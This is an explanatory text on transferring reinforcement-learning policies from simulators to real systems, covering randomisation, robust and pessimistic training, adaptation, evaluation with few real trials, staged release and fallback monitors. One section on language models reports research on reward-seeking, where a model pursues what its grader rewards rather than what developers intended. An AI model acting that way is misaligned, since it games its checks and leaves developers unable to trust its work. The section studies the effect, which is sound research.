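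Antonova and Cruciani wrote a small simulator with two moving links, a simple friction formula and random delays in the robot's movements. On the real robot, a policy trained in it succeeded in about 93 per cent of 30 trials with the tool they had used to estimate friction, and in about 83 per cent with a tool of a different material. Policies trained in V-REP, a much more detailed general-purpose simulator, failed completely, and the robot swung the tool in random directions or dropped it.

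Antonova and Cruciani blame V-REP's oversimplified model of how a robot carries out commands. The experiment does not isolate that cause, because they also varied the friction at random when training in their own simulator. It does show that a simple simulator can be better for training.

The one-variable system used earlier shows how much damage a missing delay can do. A deviation x doubles at each step if nobody acts, and each unit of action moves it by b. Under the rule u = −kx, the next deviation is (2 − bk)x, which shrinks as long as bk is between 1 and 3. If each action takes effect one step late, the deviations instead follow

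x(t+2) = 2x(t+1) − bk·x(t),

which dies away only if bk is both greater than 1 and less than 1. No value of k works. A rule that allowed for the action already on its way could succeed, but in a simulator without the delay such a rule earns nothing extra.

### Training across many simulators

Domain randomisation accepts that the engineer does not know the right parameters. At the start of each simulated episode, the training program draws a set of parameters ξ at random from a distribution p. Training then looks for the policy that maximises the average score,

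E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p.

The method needs no real data beyond what the engineer uses to choose the range. A policy for turning a tool in the gripper of a Baxter robot was an early success on real hardware. Antonova and Cruciani varied the friction by up to 10 per cent in training, yet the policy still reached the target 40 per cent of the time when they changed the friction by 250 to 500 per cent. The training for Loon's balloons also included random variations in the wind.

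The drawback is that one policy has to work for every system in the range. In the one-variable example, bk has to stay between 1 and 3 for every possible b. No fixed k can do this if the largest possible b is at least three times the smallest.

Morgenstein and colleagues argue that too much randomisation makes policies conservative, and that this has led robotics teams back towards careful measurement. They cite a 2024 study of two-legged walking for the first claim and do not measure the effect themselves. Their own company builds humanoids and has the resources to measure them extensively, which a team with one robot and little time may not have.

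### Preparing for the worst case

Robust optimisation replaces the average with the worst case. The engineer specifies a set Ξ of possible parameters, and the method looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of [min over ξ in Ξ of J(π, ξ)].

This requires only limits, not probabilities. Suppose the engineer of the one-variable system believes b is 1 but that it could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4. The table gives the total cost of correcting a deviation of 1, measured as the sum of x² + u² over all steps. The average treats the three values of b as equally likely.

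| How the engineer chooses k | k | b = 0.6 | b = 1 | b = 1.4 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best if b = 1 | 1.62 | Unlimited | 4.2 | 3.9 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Best average | 1.93 | 16.2 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 10.1 | 16.2 |
| Best worst case | 2.00 | 13.9 | 5.0 | 13.9 | 10.9 | 13.9 |

If the simulator is right, the worst-case rule performs 18 per cent worse than the rule tuned to b = 1. That loss is worth accepting here, because the rule tuned to b = 1 never settles when b is 0.6.

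The two cautious rules are close together because failure at b = 0.6 makes the cost infinite. Even if that value were very unlikely, the best average rule would need a k above 1.67 to keep its average cost finite. Where failures are mild, optimizing for the average and optimizing for the worst case can produce quite different policies, and the worst-case policy may perform much worse in ordinary conditions to protect against something that almost never happens.

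The training also takes more computing, since the program has to search for the worst parameters as well as the best policy. Dann and colleagues point out a more basic difficulty, which is that these methods often need a set of possible dynamics specified in advance, and nobody has one for a simulator learned from data.

### Penalising uncertainty

When the simulator is a neural network trained on recordings, engineers can instead make the policy avoid whatever the recordings do not cover. This is pessimism, which Dann and colleagues trace to work from 2020 on learning from fixed data. A common version replaces the simulated reward with

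r_pen(s, a) = r_sim(s, a) − λ·u(s, a),

where u estimates how uncertain the simulator is about action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for u, as in the ANYmal simulator, is the disagreement between several networks trained on the same data.

Suppose the walking robot's simulator, which overrates lunges, predicts 1 point for an ordinary step and 3 for a lunge. The networks disagree by 0.05 about the step and by 1.5 about the lunge. With λ = 2, subtracting twice the disagreement leaves 0.9 points for the step and 0 for the lunge, so the robot walks.

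Pessimism bears directly on the strong claim, that an optimised policy does worse in reality than a simple rule. Suppose that the penalties along any policy's simulated path add up to at least the error in its simulated score. Its penalised score, J_pen, then never exceeds its real one. If π is the policy with the highest penalised score and σ is the simple rule,

J_real(π) ≥ J_pen(π) ≥ J_pen(σ).

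A rule that has been running for years has produced plenty of data about its own behaviour, so its penalty is small and J_pen(σ) is close to J_real(σ). The optimised policy therefore cannot do much worse than the rule. The assumption about the penalties is the weakest part of this argument, because disagreement between networks is only a rough guide to their errors.

Too large a penalty can outweigh any reward for the task, as it did in the ANYmal audit. A penalty can also leave the simulator's error in place. Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, 2026) tested PAR, a related method that lowers the simulated reward where simulated and real behaviour differ. On a two-legged walking task, PAR's results got worse when the simulator was badly wrong because, they explain, lowering the reward does not correct the simulator's prediction of what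 happens next.

### Errors outside the assumed range

Domain randomisation, robust optimisation and pessimism can protect only against errors that the engineer's models already contain in some form. Randomisation averages over the simulators in p, and robust optimisation optimises for the worst one in Ξ. Pessimism usually measures how much a group of trained networks disagree. An error missing from all of these models changes none of the three objectives, so training doesn't prepare the controller for it.

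A policy prepared for a range of values can do worse outside that range than a policy tuned to a single value. Suppose the range was 0.6 to 1.4, but b turns out to be 1.6. Under the worst-case rule, k = 2, each deviation is 1.2 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction, so the system swings ever more widely. Under the rule tuned to b = 1, each deviation is only 0.59 times as large as the last, so the system settles.

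Widening the range helps with this error but not with a missing delay, because changing b never adds a delay to the simulator. Pessimism can also fail when something is missing from the data. If all the networks learned from recordings in which the robot never falls, they may all predict that a lunge is safe. With a disagreement of 0.1 instead of 1.5, the lunge in the earlier example is worth 2.8 points, and the robot lunges.

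*PAC Reinforcement Learning without Real-World Feedback* (Zhong, Deshmukh and Scott, 2019) proves that, with high probability, the trained policy is nearly as good as possible on average (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The theorem explicitly assumes that the real system is drawn at random from the same distribution as the simulators. An engineer can check that a measured friction coefficient lies inside the training range, but can't run the same check on an effect that the simulators leave out.

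### Adapting during operation

A policy can treat systems in the range differently if it can identify which one it is controlling. For example, the controller of the one-variable system can start with k = 2 and calculate the effect of its first action, u, as b = (x′ − 2x) ÷ u, where x and x′ are the deviations before and after that action. From the second step, it uses the best k for that value of b.

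| Controller | b = 0.6 | b = 1 | b = 1.4 | b = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses k = 2 | 13.9 | 5.0 | 13.9 | Unlimited |
| Uses k = 2 once, then adapts | 11.2 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 8.4 |

After training, an ordinary learned policy keeps the same rule for reacting to the current state, whereas an adaptive policy adjusts that rule to the system's current behavior. Dynamic Alternative Routing had the same advantage, because it changed detours whenever a call failed.

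Zhong and colleagues show how a policy can adapt without receiving any reward in the real system:

1. In each of several simulators, the algorithm learns good behaviour and records how often each observation occurs in each state.
2. It looks for one predictor that takes this pattern of observations as an input and estimates the value of each action.
3. In the real system, it collects observations, estimates their pattern and gives this to the predictor, which then recommends actions.

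They prove that this takes fewer real trials than the best guarantees known at the time for learning from rewards directly in the real system. The proof assumes that the simulators have the right rules for moving from one state to the next and differ from reality only in the observations and rewards. It also assumes that the observations reveal which environment the policy is in, so it would not apply to two warehouses that look identical but have different floors.

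Adaptation takes time, and the policy has to act before it has learned anything. The table assumes no random disturbances. When there are disturbances, a single action gives only a rough estimate of b, and the controller may need many steps to improve it, each with real consequences. The controller copes with b = 1.6 only because it calculates k from a formula. A neural network trained on values from 0.6 to 1.4 might not cope with 1.6.

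A structural error can make the adaptation produce a wrong estimate. If the action takes effect one step late, the deviation doubles after the first action, and the formula gives b = 0, as though the action had no effect.

### Tuning the simulator for real performance

The remaining methods use results from the real system during training. Anand and colleagues tune the simulator's parameters with these results to improve the policy's score on the real system rather than the simulator's predictions. The tuned values can therefore be false.

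Suppose that deviations in the real one-variable system grow by a factor of 2.2 at each step, but the simulator uses a factor of 2. An engineer who correctly measures the action's effect as b = 1 gets a rule with k = 1.62. The best rule for the real system has k = 1.84, and the engineer's rule has a 9 per cent higher control cost. Changing the simulator's b to an incorrect value of 0.87 produces the best rule, because the second error cancels the first.

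Anand and colleagues search for such settings deliberately. Their bi-level method chooses the simulator parameters θ to maximise

J_real(π_θ), where π_θ is the policy that scores best in the simulator with parameters θ.

Each round has four steps:

1. Train the policy in the current simulator for a while.
2. Work out from simulated data how the policy would change if each simulator parameter changed slightly.
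3. Run the policy in the real system and record the rewards.
4. Move the simulator parameters in the direction that should raise the real score.

The second step is the difficult one. At the end of training, the gradient g that drives the policy's parameters φ is zero. If θ changes slightly, φ has to move so that g stays at zero, which gives

dφ/dθ = −(∂g/∂φ)⁻¹ · ∂g/∂θ.

For a neural network, the matrix to invert can be very large, but the algorithm needs only its effect in one direction, which takes much less computation. Anand and colleagues also prove that the policy doesn't have to finish training in each round, as long as the simulator's parameters change slowly enough.

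One test of the method used a small simulated drone that had to hover at a given point. The simulator started with half the correct mass, and the policy trained in it made the drone settle in the wrong place. After bi-level training, the drone's performance was nearly optimal, although the simulator's mass was still wrong. The "real" drone was a second copy of the same simulator with the correct mass, so the only errors were in parameters.

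Each round requires a new set of real trials. Engineers could instead use those trials to train the policy directly, which also closed much of the gap in the drone test. Anand and colleagues argue that adjusting a few physical parameters can be more stable than adjusting a large network, and that engineers can reuse the improved simulator. However, a simulator with two errors that cancel out for one task may work poorly for another. They therefore suggest that when several settings give equally good policies, engineers choose the one that also makes the simulator's predictions most accurate.

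### Searching for the simulator's errors

Dann and colleagues, in work from May 2026, train the simulator against a policy that looks for its mistakes. Their objective is

min over simulators of [max over π of |J_real(π) − J_sim(π)|].

The quantity in brackets is the largest gap between any policy's two scores. Reducing this gap lowers the earlier limit on how far an optimised policy can fall behind a simple rule.

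Checking every policy is impossible, so the method trains one with a special reward:

1. Fit the simulator to the data collected so far.
2. Train a second network, the critic, to estimate how wrong the simulator is for each state and action.
3. Train a policy whose only reward is that error, and run it in the real system.
4. Add the new data and start again.

Dann and colleagues prove that the largest gap is at most a constant times the total error that the best error-seeking policy can collect. The constant depends on how sharply value changes between neighbouring states. In effect, the method deliberately runs the exploitation loop described earlier, but with real measurements on every pass.

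On five simulated control tasks, the simulator's prediction error was about 1.5 to 2.2 times lower than a standard simulator's in sensitive regions, such as where a foot meets the ground or a joint reaches its limit. On the pendulum task, the error in these regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076.

That comparison favors the error-seeking method, because the standard simulator learned only from the initial data, which contained few examples from the sensitive regions. In a fairer test, both methods could take a million steps in the target environment, and the standard one collected its data with a policy that tried to earn the task's reward. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the finished simulators. The policies trained in the error-seeking method's simulators came close to the best possible score on all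 four tasks, while those trained in the standard method's simulators failed on three.

The target environments were themselves physics simulators, where a crash does no damage. On a real robot, a policy rewarded for finding errors would steer the robot into falls and collisions, and would do so many times over a million steps. The method also needs a limit on how much extra weight it gives the new data. On a hopping task, the error in sensitive regions was 0.077 when Dann and colleagues limited this weight and 0.119 when they allowed much more, compared with 0.140 for the standard simulator.

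### Using the simulator only to reduce noise

Engineers can also train on real and simulated data together. Simply mixing the two often helps, but the simulator's errors then bias the policy towards behaviour that works in the simulator. Hemo and colleagues avoid this with control variates, a standard statistical technique.

Suppose a robot attempts a task from 20 starting positions and scores 50 on average. In the simulator, the same 20 positions average 62, but a hundred thousand positions average 58. The 20 positions were evidently 4 points easier than usual, so a better estimate of the robot's real average is 50 − (62 − 58) = 46. The simulator overstates the scores by 12 points, but this doesn't affect the estimate because the error is in both simulated averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

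In general, if X is the real measurement and Y the simulated one, the corrected estimate is

X − λ(Y − E[Y]).

With the best λ and unlimited simulated data, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² of its original value, where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19 per cent of the variance, and 0.5 leaves 75 per cent. A bad simulator therefore reduces the variance less, but it doesn't bias the result.

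Hemo and colleagues apply this to the part of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action. For every real step, their program resets the simulator to the same state and tries the same action. It must also correct for differences between the states the simulated robot visits and those the real one visits. The proof that the simulator adds no bias assumes this correction is exact, but in practice a trained classifier estimates it.

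The tests used simulated robots, with gravity, friction or body dimensions altered to make the simulator wrong. Plain mixing gave more accurate value estimates for a humanoid when there was very little real data, and control variates were more accurate beyond about 2,000 real samples. In policy training on a four-legged and a two-legged robot, the methods performed similarly when the simulator was slightly or moderately wrong. When it was very wrong, control variates did best on the four-legged robot and tied for best on the two-legged robot with a method that discards misleading simulated data.

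Because the target comes from real data, this approach can cope with structural errors that no one thought to include in a range. However, it cannot produce a policy without real trials, and resetting the simulator to match the real system requires that system's full state. It is easy to set a physics simulator to a robot's joint angles and speeds, but hard to reset a simulated customer to a real customer's state of mind.

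### Varied training for language models

Varied training seems to have helped Zeng and colleagues' customer-service agents too. For language models, it may also have a side effect with no obvious counterpart in a walking robot.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical framework for why some of a model's traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it expects its grader to reward, even if its developers intended something else.

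Training on more kinds of task can favour general habits over specialised ones. Suppose training consists of 1,000 rounds spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind can be reinforced in at most 100 rounds, while a habit that helps with all of them can be reinforced in all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the maximum for the specialised habit falls to 10 rounds, while the maximum for the general one stays at 1,000. Doing the task carefully is also a general habit, so variety alone does not determine which general habit wins. That also depends on how common each one is at the start and how often the grader rewards something other than good work.

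An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start.

Experiments on real models have produced conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that it can over the course of training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both experiments compared models with different amounts of training, so neither directly tests the prediction about variety.

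If the prediction is right, developers who vary the simulated users and tools to protect against a wrong simulator will also make errors in the grader more harmful. They would then need a more reliable grader as they add variety.

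## How can one tell whether a policy will hold up outside its simulator?

The easiest test is to change one parameter of the simulator, run the finished policy again without further training, and record how its score changes. Muratore and colleagues varied four parameters this way for policies that balance a ball on a tilting plate or a pole on a moving cart, with 360 runs at each setting. Policies trained in a single simulator were less robust than those trained in many when the ball's mass, the friction or the delay before an action changed. Changing the size of a gear on the motor made little difference to any of the policies.

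### Finding where the ranking reverses

A sweep is more informative if it includes the simple rule too. In an invented example, a shop orders perishable goods once a week. Its simulator assumes weekly demand averages 100 items with a standard deviation of 20. Each unsold item costs 1, and so does each request the shop can't meet. The optimised policy orders 100 items every week. The simple rule orders the average demand of the last four weeks, including requests the shop couldn't meet.

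The simple rule's order varies with chance, so its error has a standard deviation of √(20² + 20²/4) = 22.4 items, compared with 20 for the optimised policy. The average cost is about 0.8 times the standard deviation when the errors average zero. The sweep changes the true average demand and leaves the optimised order at 100:

| True average demand | Weekly cost, optimised policy | Weekly cost, simple rule |
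|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.0 | 17.8 |
| 95 or 105 | 16.5 | 17.8 |
| 90 or 110 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| 80 or 120 | 23.3 | 17.8 |

The ranking reverses when the forecast is wrong by 9.8 items, just under 10 per cent. The shop can compare this with the errors in its past forecasts. If those errors had a standard deviation of 10 items, the two policies would cost the same on average. If they were usually 3 or 4 items, the optimised policy is the better choice.

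The break-even point depends on the parameters that the sweep holds fixed. It would be about 20 items if the standard deviation of demand were 40, so engineers also need to vary several parameters together. Whether the simple rule does better also depends on how the error changes over time. If average demand alternated between 80 and 120 from week to week, the four-week average would stay near 100 and the simple rule would cost 24.5, against 23.3 for the optimised policy. A sweep can't vary something the simulator leaves out, such as customers who stop coming after finding the shelf empty.

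### Training again on fresh simulators

A policy may owe part of its score to the particular simulators it was selected on, which is the source of simulation optimisation bias. Muratore and colleagues test for this by repeating the optimisation:

1. Draw a set of simulators from the assumed range and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw several fresh sets and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
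3. Run the candidate on each fresh set, with the same random starts and noise as the reference policy, and record how much better the reference policy does.
4. Calculate an upper confidence limit on the average difference. If it is too high, start again with more simulators.

Running the simple rule on the fresh simulators too can show whether to choose it over the tuned policy, without further training. In the earlier example with 100 candidates, the winning candidate would average only 1.1 on fresh simulators with independent errors, while the simple rule would average 1.5.

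The full procedure requires a lot of simulation. With ten reference policies and sets of equal size, only one-eleventh of the simulated experience goes into training the candidate. Its main weakness is that it can miss structural errors, because the fresh simulators come from the same assumed range and all share them.

On the real plate and cart, policies trained in a single simulator failed in all but two trials. Policies trained in many simulators mostly succeeded, including those from a method that didn't use this test, so the hardware results support training in many simulators more than the test.

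### A second simulator and the distance from data

Testing a policy in a second, independently built simulator can reveal that it depends on peculiarities of the simulator it was tuned in, as the physics model did for the ANYmal robot. The policy may also fail because the second simulator is inaccurate, so it helps to check that simulator first with a policy that has a good record. Success is weak evidence if the two simulators share an assumption. For example, two streaming simulators that both replay recorded connection speeds could agree and both be wrong about how a connection responds to larger chunks.

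Engineers can also measure how far a policy's states and actions lie from the data used to build the simulator. They often use disagreement between several trained networks as a substitute for this distance. In the ANYmal audit, Singh found that disagreement ranked prediction errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps. But only 4.6 per cent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68 per cent for a well-calibrated estimate. Disagreement could identify the least reliable predictions, but it badly understated the size of their errors.

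*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) instead calculates a limit on the simulator's error that holds with a stated probability for each state and action. Either measure can mislead engineers who apply it only to simulated runs, because the policy may reach other states on the real system.

### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

Real trials are the only direct evidence of real performance, but robotics researchers often have just 20 to 40 of them. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) get more information from these trials by repeating each one in simulation with a matching object and starting position. If the robot scores 0.08 lower on average in the real trials than in the matched simulations, and a larger set of simulations averages 0.70, the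 corrected estimate of its real score is 0.62.

Combining 60 pairs of real and simulated trials with up to 700 extra simulations narrowed the confidence interval for one robot arm policy from 0.187 to 0.160. This took over 25 per cent fewer real trials than reaching the same precision without simulation. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. In another test it was close to zero, and the simulations didn't help. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of estimate to delicate handling tasks.

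*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) estimates a range for a robot's real success rate without matched pairs. To test the claim that the robot succeeds half the time, it imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each real trial in advance. If the gambler bets half the money on success, a success multiplies the money by 1.5 and a failure multiplies it by 0.5. If the claim is true, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. Reaching 20 therefore rules out the claim at 95 per cent confidence. Repeating the test for every possible success rate leaves an interval of rates that the trials haven't ruled out.

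The simulators determine only how much the gambler stakes. With the moderate stake, it takes eight successes in a row to rule out a success rate of one half. If the simulators predict almost certain success, the gambler can stake more, so that a success multiplies the money by 1.9 and a failure by 0.1, and five successes in a row are enough. If the simulators are wrong, the gambler tends to lose money and the interval stays wide, but the 5 per cent limit still holds. As results come in, the method gives more weight to the simulators that predicted them best.

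Across synthetic data and tests of three kinds of robot, Chen and Weng's intervals were on average 52 per cent narrower than those of nine other methods. The reduction was 32 per cent with up to 30 real trials and only 10 per cent with up to 10. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) used simulators to weight real trials. Their method produces a single estimate, without a guaranteed interval. For a robot arm placing a bucket, most sets of simulators gave better estimates than the plain average of up to 30 trials, but a deliberately skewed set did not.

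Both betting methods assume that scores have known limits and that trials are independent and run under the same conditions. Between trials with the arm, Mahboob and colleagues switched the robot off and let it cool for at least a minute.

Rare failures remain hard to rule out however good the simulator is. A machine that fails 9.5 per cent of the time has a one in twenty chance of getting through 30 trials without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 failure-free trials. An engineer can reach the same conclusion with fewer real trials only by trusting a simulator to represent the failure correctly.

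### Actions that nobody has tried

A policy in use keeps producing real data, but only about the actions it takes. Parikh and colleagues ask when it is worth trying other actions. If the simulator still describes the system correctly, no way of collecting data can improve on the simulator-optimal policy on average, so experiments can help only if the system has changed.

Suppose a retailer can choose between two actions, one of which earns the same amount every period. The other starts out 10 points worse, improves by 1 point in every period before the retailer first tries it, and stays at that value afterward. By period 100, a retailer who switched at the best time, around period 55, would be 2,070 points ahead of one who never switched. By period 200, the best-timed switch would be worth 9,120 points. Recalibrating the simulator every day wouldn't reveal the improvement, because the results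 of the usual action never change.

Sometimes the usual actions give indirect evidence of a change. If all sales depend on whether demand is low, medium or high, and the retailer knows how each level affects sales at every order size, sales at the usual order may reveal the new mix of demand levels. Otherwise the retailer has to try the other action, which costs money if nothing has changed. Parikh and colleagues prove that a test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 20 per cent chance of missing the change must cost, on average, at least 75 per cent of the smallest possible loss from one such trial.

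One proposal is to experiment by trying actions at random on a sample of units for a fixed period, with a limit on the loss that the simulator predicts. In a test on 999 simulated vending machines over 1,024 days, no strategy gained more than a few per cent over the simulator-optimal policy when unsold stock was cheap. When it was expensive and demand rose at many machines without showing in the sales data, experiments gained a median of 72 per cent and recalibration alone 51 per cent. Two standard methods that explore on every machine gained 35 and 50 per cent.

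Where demand hadn't changed, experiments usually cost about 2 per cent, while the exploring methods lost between 16 and 96 per cent. The simulator was useful for deciding whether to run a test and for estimating what it might cost, but using it to choose between tests worked no better than choosing at random.

### Testing a candidate on another policy's data

Data from the policy in use can sometimes show whether a new one would be safe. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) reweights the recorded runs to estimate how the new policy would perform. If the current policy takes an action 20 per cent of the time in some state and the new one would take it 40 per cent of the time, each recorded use counts double. The weights multiply along a run, so ten such actions in a row give a weight of 1,024. A few unusual runs can then dominate the estimate,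 and long tasks may need a lot of data.

Tangri and Calliess let the candidate take over only when an upper confidence bound on its average cost, calculated with the same betting technique, falls below a set threshold. Testing one candidate after another would eventually accept a bad one by chance, so they divide a fixed total risk among the tests, starting from shares of a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on, which never add up to more than the whole.

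In three benchmark tasks that used a second simulator in place of the real system, the method released unsafe policies no more often than its permitted rate and earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. The method assumes that runs are independent and that the system doesn't change. A policy can also perform well on average but still fail disastrously on rare occasions.

The method is particularly hard to apply to records from hand-written rules. For example, a rule that always takes the detour with the most free circuits never tries another in the same state, so its records contain no alternative choices to reweight. Engineers would have to add some random choices to the rule, and accept any resulting loss in performance, before they could use its data to learn much about a different policy.

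### Releasing a policy in stages

A staged release limits how much depends on the earlier tests. A typical sequence is:

1. The new policy runs alongside the simple rule and records what it would do, without acting. This catches impossible or bizarre actions but doesn't reveal their consequences.
2. A small, randomly chosen share of the units uses the new policy, while comparable units use the simple rule.
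3. The share grows only after the results of the previous stage are in.
4. A few randomly chosen units stay on the simple rule permanently, so the comparison continues as conditions change.

The Puffer trial randomised streaming visits in a similar way. Random assignment is harder when units affect one another. Parikh and colleagues assume that they don't, and give two stores that serve the same customers as an example where this assumption fails. Telephone calls share links, so a call that takes a detour under one policy may block a call under the other. The company could instead randomly assign the whole network to one policy or the other each day, but two months of traffic would then give only about 60 comparisons.

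A small trial can also overstate how well a policy will work in wide use. A new rule for sending internet data may do well when 1 per cent of computers use it, because it takes up capacity that the others leave free. That capacity may be gone once every computer uses the rule.

The number of trials needed depends on how common the failures are. Detecting a drop in blocked calls from 2 to 1.5 per cent takes about 11,000 calls under each policy, with a standard test that would find a real difference of that size four times out of five. Detecting a drop from two serious faults in 10,000 runs to one takes about 240,000 runs under each policy. Both figures assume independent outcomes, and blocked calls tend to come in clusters, so the real numbers would be higher.

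When feedback is slow, the company may be tempted to expand the new policy too soon. If it doubles the policy's share every week, starting from 1 per cent, and a fault takes four weeks to appear, the policy will control 16 per cent of the units when the first fault appears.

### Returning control to the simple rule

A monitor can switch control back to the simple rule if real performance drops or the system enters a state that engineers haven't tested. Choosing a good warning sign is hard. Singh tested on the ANYmal simulators whether small errors grow and whether predicted joint angles match predicted joint speeds, but neither check worked as an alarm during operation. Even rare false alarms add up, since a monitor that checks once a minute and gives a false alarm on one check in 1,000 will interrupt the policy about 1.4 times a day.

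Even a prompt alarm may come too late. In the one-variable system used earlier, a deviation doubles at each step if nobody acts. Suppose the action can't exceed 1 unit in either direction and each unit moves the deviation by 1. From a deviation of 0.9, the strongest correction at each step gives 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.2. From 1.1, the deviation grows even with the strongest correction, to 1.2, then 1.4, then 1.8, so no fallback rule can recover.

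If each unit of action moves the deviation by only 0.6, the limit for recovery drops from 1 to 0.6. A monitor that takes one step to react has to raise the alarm below 0.3, because the deviation may double in the meantime. If the learned policy pushes the wrong way, a deviation of 0.1 can become 0.8 in a single step, which is past the recovery limit. To prevent this, the monitor has to check each proposed action before it takes effect, as well as the state. That check also relies on a model, but the model only has to predict one step ahead and can be conservative.

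The same problem arises in larger systems. A robot that has learned to run may be moving too fast for a rule designed to keep it standing. A telephone network congested by too many detoured calls may stay congested after it returns to a rule without trunk reservation.

Engineers can look for such traps by starting the simple rule from states that the learned policy has reached. If they do this in a simulator, the test is subject to the simulator's errors. They can get evidence from real units by switching control to the simple rule at random moments early in a staged release, when few units are at risk. However, these switches will seldom occur in the extreme states where the simple rule is most likely to fail.
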